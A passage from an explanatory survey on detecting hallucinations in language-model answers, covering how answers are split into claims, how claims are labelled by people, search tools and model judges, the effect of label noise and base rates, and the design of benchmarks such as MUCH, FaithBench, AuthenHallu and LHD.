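All these splitters write new sentences. The alternative is to mark spans, which are continuous stretches of the answer's own text, but deciding where a span starts and ends is difficult. Dentan and colleagues mention an answer with a wrong price, $1,699, which the model produced as four tokens: the dollar sign, "1", the comma and "699". A correct price could also have contained a dollar sign and a comma, so the choice between marking all four tokens and marking only "1" and "699" is arbitrary.

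Obeso and colleagues reduce this problem by marking entities, such as people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has fairly clear boundaries, so a detector can score it before the sentence ends. Marking it in place also preserves its link to the answer's tokens, which rewriting a claim would break. They argue that marking entities instead of whole claims loses little, because a false claim typically contains an invented or misused entity. Their labelling model has to copy each entity word for word from the answer, and their program discards any copy it can't find there. In the Wren sentence, the entities would be "1650", "Gresham College" and possibly the title of the chair. The instructions require an entity to be correct in its sentence, so "1650" counts as an error even though it is a real year.

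This works less well when the names are right but the relation between them is wrong. Suppose the biography had said that Wren designed the new St Paul's before the Great Fire. Wren, the cathedral and the fire all existed, and the mistake is in the word "before". Obeso and colleagues concede that many factual errors are like this.

In practice, their labelling model often marks a longer span as an entity, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". These cases are a minority, since half of the marked spans are no longer than five tokens and 90% are no longer than 13. Longer spans catch errors that a strict list of names and dates would miss, but a detector has to wait longer to judge them, which loses part of the benefit of choosing entities.

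### Cutting by rule

The MUCH benchmark splits answers without a language model. Its program, which Dentan and colleagues call a segmenter, works as follows:

1. A standard tool divides the answer into words and punctuation marks.
2. The program begins a new unit at each punctuation mark and each stopword, meaning a very common word such as "he", "of" or "at". If several of these come in a row, only the first begins a unit. The tool leaves a full stop attached to the word before it, so the program begins the next unit just after that word.
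3. The program now knows the character at which each unit starts. It goes through the language model's tokens in order, and when a token's last character lies beyond the next starting point, that token opens the next unit.

On the Wren sentence this gives five units:

- In 1650
- , he was appointed
- a professor
- of astronomy
- at Gresham College

The comma, "he" and "was" are consecutive, so together they start a single unit. MUCH's guidelines apply the label "incorrect" only to the part that is wrong, which here would be the first unit.

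Segmenting the whole dataset took 0.2% of the time the models needed to write the answers. The program is deterministic and runs offline. It relies on lists of stopwords, and Dentan and colleagues have tried it only on English, French, Spanish and German.

Many of the units, however, are not claims in the ordinary sense. They average only about five tokens across the dataset. "Of astronomy" is neither true nor false without the rest of the sentence, and it would be useless as a search query. The rule can also split a name. "University of Oxford" becomes "University" and "of Oxford", so a model that names the wrong university could get two errors for one mistake. Fragments such as "a professor" add correct units that contain very little information. An error rate from MUCH is therefore not comparable with one based on atomic facts, even for the same answers.

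### Tying claims to tokens

Dentan and colleagues accept these fragments because a white-box detector uses numbers attached to individual tokens. To score the claim about the year, it needs the numbers for the token "1650". If the program links the claim to the wrong words, even a good detector will use the wrong numbers.

A rewritten claim is harder to match to the tokens in the answer. If a splitter replaces "he" with "Wren", no token in the original sentence matches "Wren". The same is true of every word a splitter adds to make a claim clear.

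Fadeeva and colleagues solved this with a second prompt, which gave a language model the claim and the original sentence and asked it to list, in order, the sentence's words from which the claim follows. This matching failed for about 5% of claims in answers by Vicuna 13B, an open-weight model from 2023. The matching model sometimes declined to answer or listed words that weren't in the sentence. Fadeeva and colleagues left these claims out of their tests. Claims that the splitter had reworded heavily are presumably the hardest to match, so the excluded claims may not be a random sample. Dentan and colleagues consider a 5% failure rate unacceptable for many applications, because users would get no score for those claims. Their segmenter avoids the problem because each unit is a run of tokens from the answer.

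One token can also belong to several claims, as "appointed" does in the three-way split. When Fadeeva and colleagues highlight doubtful text, they leave a word unmarked if it belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim. This would work for the Wren sentence, where only the year would be highlighted. But if every word of a false claim also belongs to some reliable claim, the reader sees no warning.

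Researchers disagree about how much computation splitting adds. Dentan and colleagues argue that using a language model to rewrite every claim takes at least as much computation as writing the answer. Shelmanov and colleagues expect a small model trained for the job to add a negligible amount, but they used GPT-4o in their own experiments. Their timings leave out claim extraction, as do those of Fadeeva and colleagues, so the overheads both teams report cover only scoring.

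### Checking a splitter

A splitter can distort results in several ways. Suppose an answer makes 20 separate claims and 4 are false, so the true error rate is 20%.

To check coverage, someone can list the verifiable pieces of information in a sample of sentences and see which of them appear in the claims. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, 4 of them false, for a rate of 20%. If the splitter misses two of the false claims, the rate falls to 2/18, or 11%. The detector's results won't reveal the omission, because a missing claim has neither a label nor a score. If the splitter instead keeps all 20 claims but adds five opinions or metaphors, all marked unsupported, the rate rises to 9/25, or 36%.

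Each claim should contain one piece of information, so a split should be checked for claims that could be half right and claims that repeat each other. If the splitter joins the 20 claims into 10 pairs and the 4 false ones fall into different pairs, the rate doubles from 20% to 40%. If it extracts one false claim three times, the rate is 6/22, or 27%, and a detector that catches this one error gets credit for catching three.

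**Meaning outside the answer.** Each claim should follow from the original text, and its verdict should be the same with or without the surrounding context. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, restoring the context changed the verdict for roughly one claim in eight, which would be two or three of the 20. These errors are easy to overlook because they can cancel out. If one true claim becomes false and one false claim becomes true, the rate is still 20%, but the two wrong labels make a detector's training or evaluation less reliable.

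The simplest check of repeatability is to split the same answers twice and compare the lists of claims. Language models can give different results from one run to the next, and Dentan and colleagues complain that some papers don't even report which version they used. If a second run adds eight trivially true claims, the hallucination rate drops from 4/20, or 20%, to 4/28, or 14%. Scores for detectors tested on different runs are therefore not directly comparable. Publishing the claims with their token positions avoids this problem because later researchers can score the same units.

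## Labelling each claim

Once an answer has been split into claims, a person or a program has to decide which ones are false. Trained detectors learn from these labels, and researchers score every detector, trained or not, by comparing its output with them. A detector can therefore learn a labelling mistake and then score higher for repeating it on a test set labelled the same way.

### Checking by hand

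A human checker reads the question and the whole answer, picks one claim, looks in the agreed sources for a passage that settles it, and labels it. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), annotators started from the reference answer supplied with each question and used outside sources only if it did not settle a specific fact. One annotator labelled all 900 answers, and a second independently labelled 300 of them to show how much the result depended on the annotator.

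Labelling claims by hand is slow: Dentan and colleagues found that MUCH's checkers got through about 350 an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 195 hours to label the 68,000 claims in Mistral 7B's training biographies. The true figure is probably higher, because MUCH's checkers started from a Wikipedia page with the answer, whereas someone checking where a minor architect went to school would have to find a source first.

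Careful annotators also disagree about labels. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, report that two of them independently labelled the same 300 claims and agreed on 78%. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all, so some of the problems came from the splitter.

### Checking with a search engine

Many automated checkers build on SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into facts, rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own, and drop the irrelevant ones. For each remaining fact, the model runs five Google searches and uses the results to classify the fact as supported or not.

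SAFE's weak point is its evidence, because its model sees only the snippets on Google's results page. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *FaStfact* that such snippets averaged 24 words, while the full web pages averaged about 7,050. More searches don't necessarily help, because they often return the same text. In a case from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), repetitive and misleading snippets led SAFE to accept the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A simpler checker that ran one search and read the top five results more closely judged the claim correctly.

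FaStfact, Wan and colleagues' system, searches the web less often but reads more text. A language model extracts the claims from a long stretch of the answer at a time and, in the same pass, gives each claim a provisional verdict from memory. The program keeps that verdict only if it is definite and the model gave a high probability to the token that expresses it. For the other claims, the program searches the web, downloads whole pages, picks out the passages that best match the claim, and asks a model for a verdict based on those passages. With the same underlying model, FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with about 49,600 for SAFE.

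Wan and colleagues found that FaStfact's verdicts on whether a claim was supported matched human ones 92.9% of the time on their own benchmark and 87.5% of the time on biographies. FaStfact's summary score for those biographies, which reflects both accuracy and the number of claims, was 0.68, compared with 0.52 from the human labels, so it seems to have scored them too high.

JointCQ uses a fine-tuned model to write each claim together with a short search query. The query goes to Google, and a second model reads the top ten snippets and labels the claim. When Xu and colleagues searched for the claims themselves instead, the F1 score for hallucinations fell by 4.8 points. This score combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of flags that are correct. The complete system classified 74% of answers correctly in a dataset of English and Chinese and 81% in a purely Chinese one,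 counting an answer as hallucinated if any of its claims was.

A search-based checker can also serve as the detector, and Xu and colleagues present theirs as one, but the reader then has to wait for the searches and the developer has to pay for them with every answer. With a small trained detector, the developer pays for the training labels only once. If the same checker is both the detector and the source of the test labels, its score will also be perfect whether or not its labels are correct, because it is being compared with itself.

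### Asking a strong model

Shelmanov and colleagues label claims without a search step. They ask GPT-4o about each claim, let it reason in writing, and then ask it to sum up its answer in one word. Labelling one model's answers to 3,300 biography requests cost about $100, or roughly 0.15 cents per claim for Mistral 7B.

They compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones in four languages. The last column here follows from the share of false claims in each sample.

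| Language | Claims checked | Accuracy of GPT-4o | Accuracy of always answering "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 97% | 83.5% |
| Russian | 275 | 89% | 84.4% |
| Chinese | 100 | 91% | 65.0% |
| German | 98 | 83% | 80.6% |

The English result is good, although a sample of 97 leaves a plausible range of about 91% to 99%. The German result is hardly better than labelling every claim true, which would have produced about two more errors in 98 claims. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the 19 false German claims GPT-4o caught. Weaker labels outside English make it harder to compare detectors across languages.

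Obeso and colleagues give the labelling model, Claude 4 Sonnet, web access. It reads the whole answer, copies out each name, date, quantity or citation, searches for it, and returns a label with a brief reason. Its instructions are to ignore small technicalities, look for things the answering model made up, and report insufficient information instead of guessing when it can't confirm something. A check ensures that every copied span occurs in the answer, because the labelling model hallucinates too. In one illustration, the labelling model reports an error in the size of an investment by Accel Partners, a firm that the answer never mentioned.

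Obeso and colleagues audited these labels in several ways. A person looked up 50 entities and agreed with 84% of the labels, though the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. For a larger test, they had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages as conversation and then insert subtle errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes, in known places. The labelling model caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in the unaltered text. It missed the other 175 errors because it didn't extract the altered spans, and it correctly labelled every altered span it did extract.

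A stronger model, Claude Opus 4, also relabelled 224 answers. The detectors' scores changed by only about 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the labels are consistent, but two models from one company may well make the same mistakes.

### When most claims are true

A false-alarm rate of 15.8% sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on the base rate, meaning the share of claims that really are false. Take 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. With the rates that Obeso and colleagues measured, the labeller catches 81 of the false claims and also flags 142 of the 900 true ones. That makes 223 "hallucinated" labels, of which 81 are right, or 36%. In general,

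$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the share of false claims that the labeller catches, and $f$ the share of true claims that it flags. At a base rate of 30%, the result is 69%.

Catching more false claims would help little. At a base rate of 10%, only 41% of flags would be correct even if the detector caught every false claim. Halving the false alarms would raise that share to 53%.

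Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because nearly all the "supported" labels are correct and they outnumber the others. In the 10% example, 839 of the 1,000 labels are right, which happens to match the 84% agreement in the human check.

The same imbalance appears in errors that models made on their own. Amatya and colleagues checked the labels that VeriScore's search-based checker gave to answers by Llama-3.1-8B and several retrained versions of it. Where both annotators agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, partly because it gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which the search finds nothing. The labels also depend on the source. When they checked biographies against passages from the person's Wikipedia article alone, the passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

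A good audit result can also depend on the base rate of incorrect answers. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini flagged 99.5% of the answers that people had marked incorrect and 8.5% of the correct ones. Nearly half the answers in that test were incorrect, so 91% of its flags were right. If 10% of the answers had been incorrect, the same two rates would have made 57% of its flags right. The test was also somewhat easier because it left out 147 answers that the judge had first called hallucinated and then, on a second look, factual.

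Wrong labels make a good detector look inaccurate. In the 10% example, a perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 false claims. Measured against the labels, it would appear to raise 19 false alarms and miss 142 of the 223 claims labelled as hallucinations.

Labelling errors can also mislead a detector in training. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) corrupted 15% of the labels in a dataset in different ways. Some of the errors came from a model judge, some imitated annotators who disagree with their colleagues, and some were random flips. Detectors did worse with noisy labels. The source of the noise matters because a detector can learn a labeller's habits but not random flips. If the labeller tends to flag true claims about little-known people, the detector may learn to flag claims about little-known people.

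### Planted and natural errors

The rates of 80.6% and 15.8% come from a test with planted errors, and natural errors may be easier or harder to label. In the test by Obeso and colleagues, Wikipedia contained every original fact, so a search could confirm the true entities and contradict the altered ones. When a model writes from memory about an obscure chemist, a search finds less evidence, and the labeller would probably flag more than 15.8% of true entities. An invented court case, though, may be easier to catch than a date that is off by two years. Obeso and colleagues warn that the test may overestimate performance. The 36% and 69% are best read as an illustration of how label errors add up, since nobody has measured the labeller's two rates on the natural errors in the dataset.

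Training detectors on planted errors causes a different problem, because good results on planted errors don't necessarily transfer to natural ones. *Mycelium* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks by whether a model made the errors during its normal task, researchers set up conditions that made errors more likely, or researchers planted the errors directly.

Planted errors can mislead a white-box detector, which uses the model's hidden states or probabilities. If somebody changes 1657 to 1650 in a finished text, the model never generated the wrong year, so a researcher has to get those values by running the altered text through the model as if the model had written it. The detector may then learn to recognise words the model wouldn't have used, which doesn't help it detect the false words the model does use. Shelmanov and colleagues therefore avoid planted errors and train only on text the model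 wrote.

Detectors that read only text can also pick up the wrong signal. In *Lost in Speech* (2026), researchers trained detectors on machine-made fakes, then had a model rewrite truthful Russian articles without changing any facts. One detector flagged 35% of the original articles and all of the rewritten ones. Another flagged 59% of the rewritten articles, compared with 89% of actual fakes, so it had learned something about truth as well as style. Both detectors still did about as well on real-world material as on the planted test set, at least in the original text.

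The method of planting errors also affects how hard they are to find. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested methods for telling a true answer from a false one, where guessing gives 50%. They succeeded on 88% to 97% of pairs from HaluEval, a benchmark with false answers written by a language model, but on only 69% to 78% of pairs with false answers written by people. When Claude wrote new false answers to the same questions that the people had used, those were about as hard to detect as the human ones, so machine-written errors are not always easier to detect.

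Some evidence supports training detectors on planted errors. *HalluPeer* (2026) inserted errors into peer reviews of scientific papers, trained a detector on them, and tested it on 1,161 real reviews from another conference. The detector found all 20 genuine hallucinations, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, it also raised about 250 false alarms. An editor could use such a detector to decide which reviews to read again, but its flags would make poor labels.

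### Agreement between labellers

Two labellers who mostly answer "supported" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of claims on which the two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose each labeller marks 10 of 100 claims false and they agree on 90. Then $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is only 0.44. If each had marked half the claims false, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

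The two annotators in Amatya and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.50, and the two in Valjakka and colleagues had a score of 0.81. Researchers commonly call scores from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial agreement and higher scores almost perfect. The annotators in Valjakka and colleagues probably had an easier task, because they labelled short answers that came with a reference.

To clean up their labels, Dentan and colleagues kept only the answers to which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the same labels throughout. Each model received the summary box and the three most relevant passages from the question's Wikipedia page. Labelling cost about $50 in total. Before the filter, kappa was 0.753 between the models and 0.797 between two people who labelled a sample of the answers. Kappa between the two people was 0.922 on a new sample drawn after the filter.

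To achieve this improvement, the filter removed 24% of the answers, which contained 39% of the claims. The totals imply that the removed answers averaged 8.5 claims and the remaining ones 4.26. (Dentan and colleagues give 5.30 for the removed answers, but that is the average for all answers before the filter.) Any rule that requires complete agreement is more likely to remove long answers. If two models disagreed on 5% of claims at random, an answer with 4 claims would have an 81% chance of being kept, and one with 12 claims would have a 54% chance.

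The filter therefore made the labels cleaner and the test easier. People agreed more after filtering partly because it had removed the ambiguous claims.

Two models can also agree on a wrong label. After the filter, kappa between the models' shared label and each of the two people's labels was 0.82 and 0.85, still below the 0.92 between the people. Many of the remaining disagreements arose because the Wikipedia page lacked the information. Both models came from OpenAI and read the same passages, so they could easily make the same mistakes. At 350 claims an hour, one person could have labelled the roughly 13,400 discarded claims in about 38 hours, and the benchmark would have kept its long answers.

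### What the judge looks for, and what it has wrong

Changing the instructions to a model judge can affect the labels more than changing the judge. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges two kinds of instruction. One was to mark an answer as hallucinated if the reference didn't support everything in it. The other was to mark it only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific detail. The labels should differ when an answer adds a true detail that isn't in the reference, for example if the reference gives only "1657" and the answer correctly adds that the chair was in astronomy.

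With the first instruction, GPT-5.4 marked 297 of Mistral 7B's 300 answers as hallucinated, while the human annotator had marked 153. With the second, it made 57 errors instead of 144, and kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 did almost equally well with both. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller judge, did worse with the second instruction. On the same answers, its false alarms fell from 65 to 2, but the number of hallucinated answers it missed rose from 43 to 117 of the 153.

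Better instructions can't correct a falsehood that the judge has learned. If many web pages wrongly gave 1650 as the year of Wren's appointment, Mistral 7B would write that date with high probability, and GPT-4o, working from memory, might well accept it. The detector would learn to treat a confidently written false date as true. Testing wouldn't reveal the error, because Shelmanov and colleagues label their test sets with the same procedure as their training data. Xu and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that check their own output, which may have the same gaps when they check as when they write. Searching the web helps unless the web repeats the mistake, but FaStfact skips the search when its model is confident, so it is exposed to the same problem.

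It is harder to say whether judges are especially lenient towards their own answers. With the second instruction, Llama-3-8B missed 63% of its own hallucinated answers and 76% of Mistral 7B's, so it seems to be a weak judge in general. Valjakka and colleagues report such cases separately and draw no conclusions from them.

### How to audit a set of labels

An audit needs a few hundred claims and two people with access to good sources.

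1. Give the people and the model judge the same written definition, including what to do when there is no evidence.
2. Draw claims at random from the flagged ones and, separately, from the accepted ones. A plain random sample of 100 claims at a base rate of 10% would contain only about ten false ones. About 80 claims from a group are enough to estimate a share near 70% to within ten percentage points. Getting within five takes about 320. Each language and subject needs its own sample.
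3. Have both people label the claims without seeing the automatic labels, and record how certain they are.
4. Have them read some complete answers as well and list any false statements that never became claims. Obeso and colleagues' missed errors would not have turned up in a sample of labelled entities.
5. Then show them the automatic verdicts with the reasons. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts first labelled claims alone and then reviewed the verdicts of a checking agent, knowing that both sides had made mistakes. They changed a label when the agent had better evidence, and later repeated the exercise with a stronger agent. It is worth keeping the first set of labels too, since people may give in to a fluent explanation.
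6. Report how many flagged and how many accepted claims turned out true and false, along with kappa between the two people. A single accuracy figure is not enough.
7. Correct the base rate. If the judge flags 22.3% of all claims, 36% of the flags are right and 2.5% of the accepted claims are false, then the true rate is $0.223 \times 0.36 + 0.777 \times 0.025$, or about 10%.
8. Repeat the audit after any change to the judge, its instructions or its sources.

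Checking where models disagree with the labels finds errors more quickly, but it can't replace the random sample. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes such a search in cybersecurity tests. A program flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half the models had chosen the same answer and the official key marked it wrong. GPT-5.4, with access to authoritative sources, checked 998 of them and found the official answer at fault in 23.8%. That figure covers only the flagged questions, and the error rate across the whole benchmark could be far lower.

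## Choosing a benchmark

Researchers use the word "benchmark" for two kinds of test. A detector benchmark is a collection of stored answers with labels, and a detector scores well if its flags match the labels. A model benchmark is a collection of prompts with a checking procedure. Researchers run a model on the prompts, check what it writes and report how often it is wrong. That rate doesn't show whether a detector would have caught the errors.

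Benchmarks for models and benchmarks for detectors depend on each other. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes a ranking of models that Vectara has run since 2023 using its own detector, HHEM. Any mistakes HHEM makes carry over into the ranking. Conversely, a set of prompts becomes a detector benchmark once somebody runs a model on it and labels the answers.

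### Prompts for testing models

*FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 10,156 prompts that call for long factual answers, for example on tenants' rights under Britain's Protection from Eviction Act 1977. Language models wrote candidate questions from Wikipedia titles and related passages. The researchers kept only the questions on which fewer than 60% of the Llama models' claims were supported, according to a version of VeriScore. Finally, 39 people edited or rejected prompts that were ambiguous, hypothetical, unsafe, unanswerable or likely to have a different answer later.

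This editing matters because faulty prompts can look like hard ones. LongFact, an older set that a language model wrote, includes a question about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, before the United States existed. In the hard part of FactBench, another set, 16% of the prompts contain words like "best" or "top", which invite opinions that no checker can confirm.

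People checked 100 sentences from each of six leading models of the time, all of which had retrieved passages to draw on. On LongFact, most of the models had over 90% of their claims supported. The figure was about 85% on the hard part of FactBench, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on FACTORY's 421 hardest prompts. The last figure is partly due to selection, since Chen and colleagues chose those prompts because Claude and GPT models had scored around 50% on them, and both families were among the six. But the prompts also seem to be hard because their subjects are obscure. When the researchers replaced 100 of them with simple questions about the names they mentioned, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better but still struggled.

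*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the answering model has to cite a source for each factual claim. A judge model then fetches the full source, including PDFs, and checks whether it exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, even if it is true but cites the wrong paper.

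Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. These averages are hard to interpret because they mix the share of hallucinated claims in three subjects with the share of failed answers in programming, where a single nonexistent function fails the whole answer, so it is better to read the subjects separately. With web search, Opus 4.5's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines but rose slightly on programming.

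The breakdown by type of error is more useful for building a detector. On research questions, web search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share whose source didn't support the content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, but for GPT-5.2 it fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A detector trained to spot invented citations would therefore miss most of the errors that remain when a model can search.

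Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer recurred later in the conversation, so a detector benchmark built from such conversations would count some errors more than once. They also asked 350 short questions and found that models were more likely to decline to answer when an artwork or paper was made up than when it was real but little known. Tests built on made-up items may therefore miss the cases in which models guess most.

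Labelling these conversations would take a lot of time. To validate the judge, two postgraduates labelled a little over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. This took them around ten hours, so they worked at a small fraction of the speed of MUCH's checkers. The judge agreed with the postgraduates on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5%.

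### Labelled answers for testing detectors

Detector benchmarks label units ranging from a few words to a whole reply. *Hallu Entity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labels every meaningful word or phrase in a set of biographies. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) marks spans in summaries. LHD, the benchmark from *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), labels the sentences of long articles. AuthenHallu, from *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), has one label per chatbot reply. Wan and colleagues built FaStfact-Bench to test their claim checker. The table's figures for LM-Polygraph, Mu-SHROOM, PsiloQA and RAGTruth come from a comparison by Dentan and colleagues.

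| Benchmark | What gets a label | Size | Who divided or labelled the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCH | fragment of a few words | 4,873 answers, 20,751 claims | a program divided them; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled them |
| LM-Polygraph claim set | claim | 818 items | a language model divided them |
| Mu-SHROOM | span | about 2,400 items | people |
| PsiloQA | span | about 70,000 items | a language model |
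| RAGTruth | span | about 18,000 items | people |
| HalluEntity | word or phrase | 157 biographies, 18,785 entities | GPT-4o, from existing fact labels; people corrected the result |
| FaithBench | span | 660 summaries | 11 people |
| FaStfact-Bench | claim | 400 answers | a model extracted claims; people corrected and labelled them |
| LHD | sentence | articles on 300 subjects | three people |
| AuthenHallu | whole reply | 800 replies | three people |

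Six of these sets show how much the answers themselves vary.

| Benchmark | Typical answer | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| MUCH | 24.5 tokens | four small open-weight models, in four languages |
| AuthenHallu | 134 tokens | chatbots talking to real users in 2023, in English |
| HalluEntity | about 200 words | GPT-3.5 |
| FaStfact-Bench | about 18 claims | questions from five earlier benchmarks |
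| LHD | 644 tokens | a language model told to write in the style of Wikipedia |
| FaithBench | summary of a short English passage | ten models available in 2024 |

HalluEntity has a low base rate of hallucination because it labels small units. Its ChatGPT biographies and fact labels come from the FActScore study, in which Wikipedia did not support 42% of the facts, but only 15% of HalluEntity's entities are hallucinated. A biography contains about 120 entities, and most are ordinary words and phrases that don't make any fact false.

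HalluEntity also has a positional bias. Yeh and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 9% among the first six words of a sentence and 36% among the last six. A trained detector could therefore do better than chance just by learning a word's position in the sentence. Anyone who trains a detector on these biographies should compare it with one that uses only word position.

FaStfact-Bench is meant for systems that extract claims and look them up. Annotators started from the claims FaStfact had extracted, and on average they left 14.8 per answer unchanged, revised 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2. This is much quicker than starting from nothing, but it probably favours FaStfact, because another claim extractor could lose points for dividing the same answer in a different but sensible way. The benchmark's five sources vary a lot in difficulty. By the human labels, the answers' summary score was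 0.90 on ExpertQA's questions and 0.52 on biographies.

### What MUCH contains

Dentan and colleagues built MUCH from factual questions in the Mu-SHROOM test set, about 200 each in English, French, Spanish and German. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B each answered every question twice, with different settings for how freely the program picks less likely tokens. This produced 6,448 answers, and 4,873 remained after filtering for disagreements between the two labelling models.

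MUCH stores 24 logits for every token, while the older sets that Dentan and colleagues compared, including the first five below MUCH in the longer table above, have at most one. Logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and MUCH keeps those of the 24 tokens the model scored highest at each position. Fadeeva and colleagues' method needs only ten, so a researcher can test most new formulas of this sort without running the models. MUCH doesn't include hidden states, but a researcher can get them by running each stored answer through the model that generated it, since all four models are open-weight.

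MUCH does not test long outputs. Its answers average 97 characters, and the sentence about Wren's professorship alone has 69. In a biography, an early mistake can lead to several more, and a date in one paragraph can clash with a date three paragraphs later. An answer of one or two sentences has little room for either problem. A good score on MUCH shows that a detector can find the wrong fragment in a short reply to a factual question, in the four languages covered. Even with fine-grained labels, it doesn't show that the detector can do the same in a page of text.

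### How the selection of items shapes the result

To focus annotation on hard cases, Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and ranked the source passages by how often the detectors disagreed. They kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten models' summaries, then removed those with noisy text. Annotators marked each suspicious span as unwanted, questionable or benign. A span is benign if the passage doesn't support it but a reader would accept it as true or sensible.

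GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the 12 detectors tested, with a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. The other 11 scored between 45% and 56%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of clean summaries that it leaves unflagged, so guessing gives 50%.

These scores are low partly because of how the summaries were selected. If two detectors disagree on every item in a set, exactly one of them is right each time, so their accuracies average 50%, however good both are on other items. The effect is weaker in FaithBench, which used five detectors and includes some summaries on which they agreed, but it still pushes their scores towards 50%. MiniCheck is a better guide to how hard the summaries are because it wasn't used to select them. Its three versions scored between 50.5% and 55.0%, so the summaries do seem to be hard. Bao and colleagues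 warn that their rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries. Their scores are also based on one label per summary, not on the labelled spans.

Ren and colleagues built AuthenHallu from real conversations. They object that other benchmarks either instruct a model to hallucinate or use questions tidier than what people really type. They started from a million logged conversations and labelled 400 of them, each with two questions and two replies. Hallucinations appeared in 31.4% of the replies, and in 60.0% of those about mathematics and numbers. They also tested ordinary language models as detectors and judged them inadequate for real-world use.

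That 31.4% includes replies that don't fit the question as well as false claims. In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamine, and the reply is labelled a hallucination because it describes the drug instead. Only 157 of the 800 replies, or just under 20%, conflict with facts. The selection of conversations also favours typical requests over strange ones. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, dropped groups of requests for stories and code, sorted the rest into clusters and took the ones closest to the centre of each cluster. The labels have weaknesses too. The agreement score between the three annotators was 0.59 on the first 200 conversations, and only one of them labelled the other 200.

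LHD was designed to contain facts that depend on each other across a long text. For example, a detector that checks one sentence at a time can't detect a conflict between Wren's year of birth at the start of an article and his age at some event near the end. Li and colleagues measured such links with a long-dependency score, and compared LHD with PHD, an older benchmark of short articles, and with versions of PHD that they generated under different instructions.

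| Set | Average tokens | Long-dependency score |
|---|---|---|
| PHD | 111 | 0.96 |
| PHD, with long answers required | 587 | 7.51 |
| PHD, with linked facts required | 226 | 10.42 |
| LHD, with both required | 644 | 29.39 |

Prompts that asked only for length produced long articles with few connections between facts, so a benchmark can have long answers without testing connected facts. But Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to produce dense, connected facts, and an ordinary biography from a chatbot may look more like the second row. They report that their detector, which links facts in a graph and compares several answers to the same prompt, beat the alternatives at both the sentence and article levels. The sentence-level results deserve more attention because a single false sentence makes a whole article count as hallucinated.

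### What a benchmark should have

Three groups each built a benchmark around what they found missing. Dentan and colleagues wanted token-level numbers, Ren and colleagues wanted real users, and Li and colleagues wanted distant connections. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* instead lists the properties that a detector benchmark needs for effective evaluation, and none of the existing benchmarks it compares has them all.

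The two biggest gaps are long source documents and realistic labelling errors. Benchmarks in which a model answers from supplied documents rarely include long ones, partly because checking an answer against a long text is laborious. No benchmark came with realistic labelling errors, although anyone who trains a detector outside a research project will have some in their data.

The paper's new benchmark, TRIVIA+, is designed to fill both gaps. People labelled its answers, and its source documents are longer than those in any earlier benchmark of this kind. It also includes three alternative sets of labels with errors that depend on the item, so researchers can measure how much training on them worsens a detector's performance. Popular detectors fell well short of a perfect score on document-grounded benchmarks, including TRIVIA+. Asking a language model to judge the answer was competitive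 with more elaborate methods.

The length that TRIVIA+ adds is in the documents. For long answers, LHD is still the more relevant test.

### Answers from superseded models

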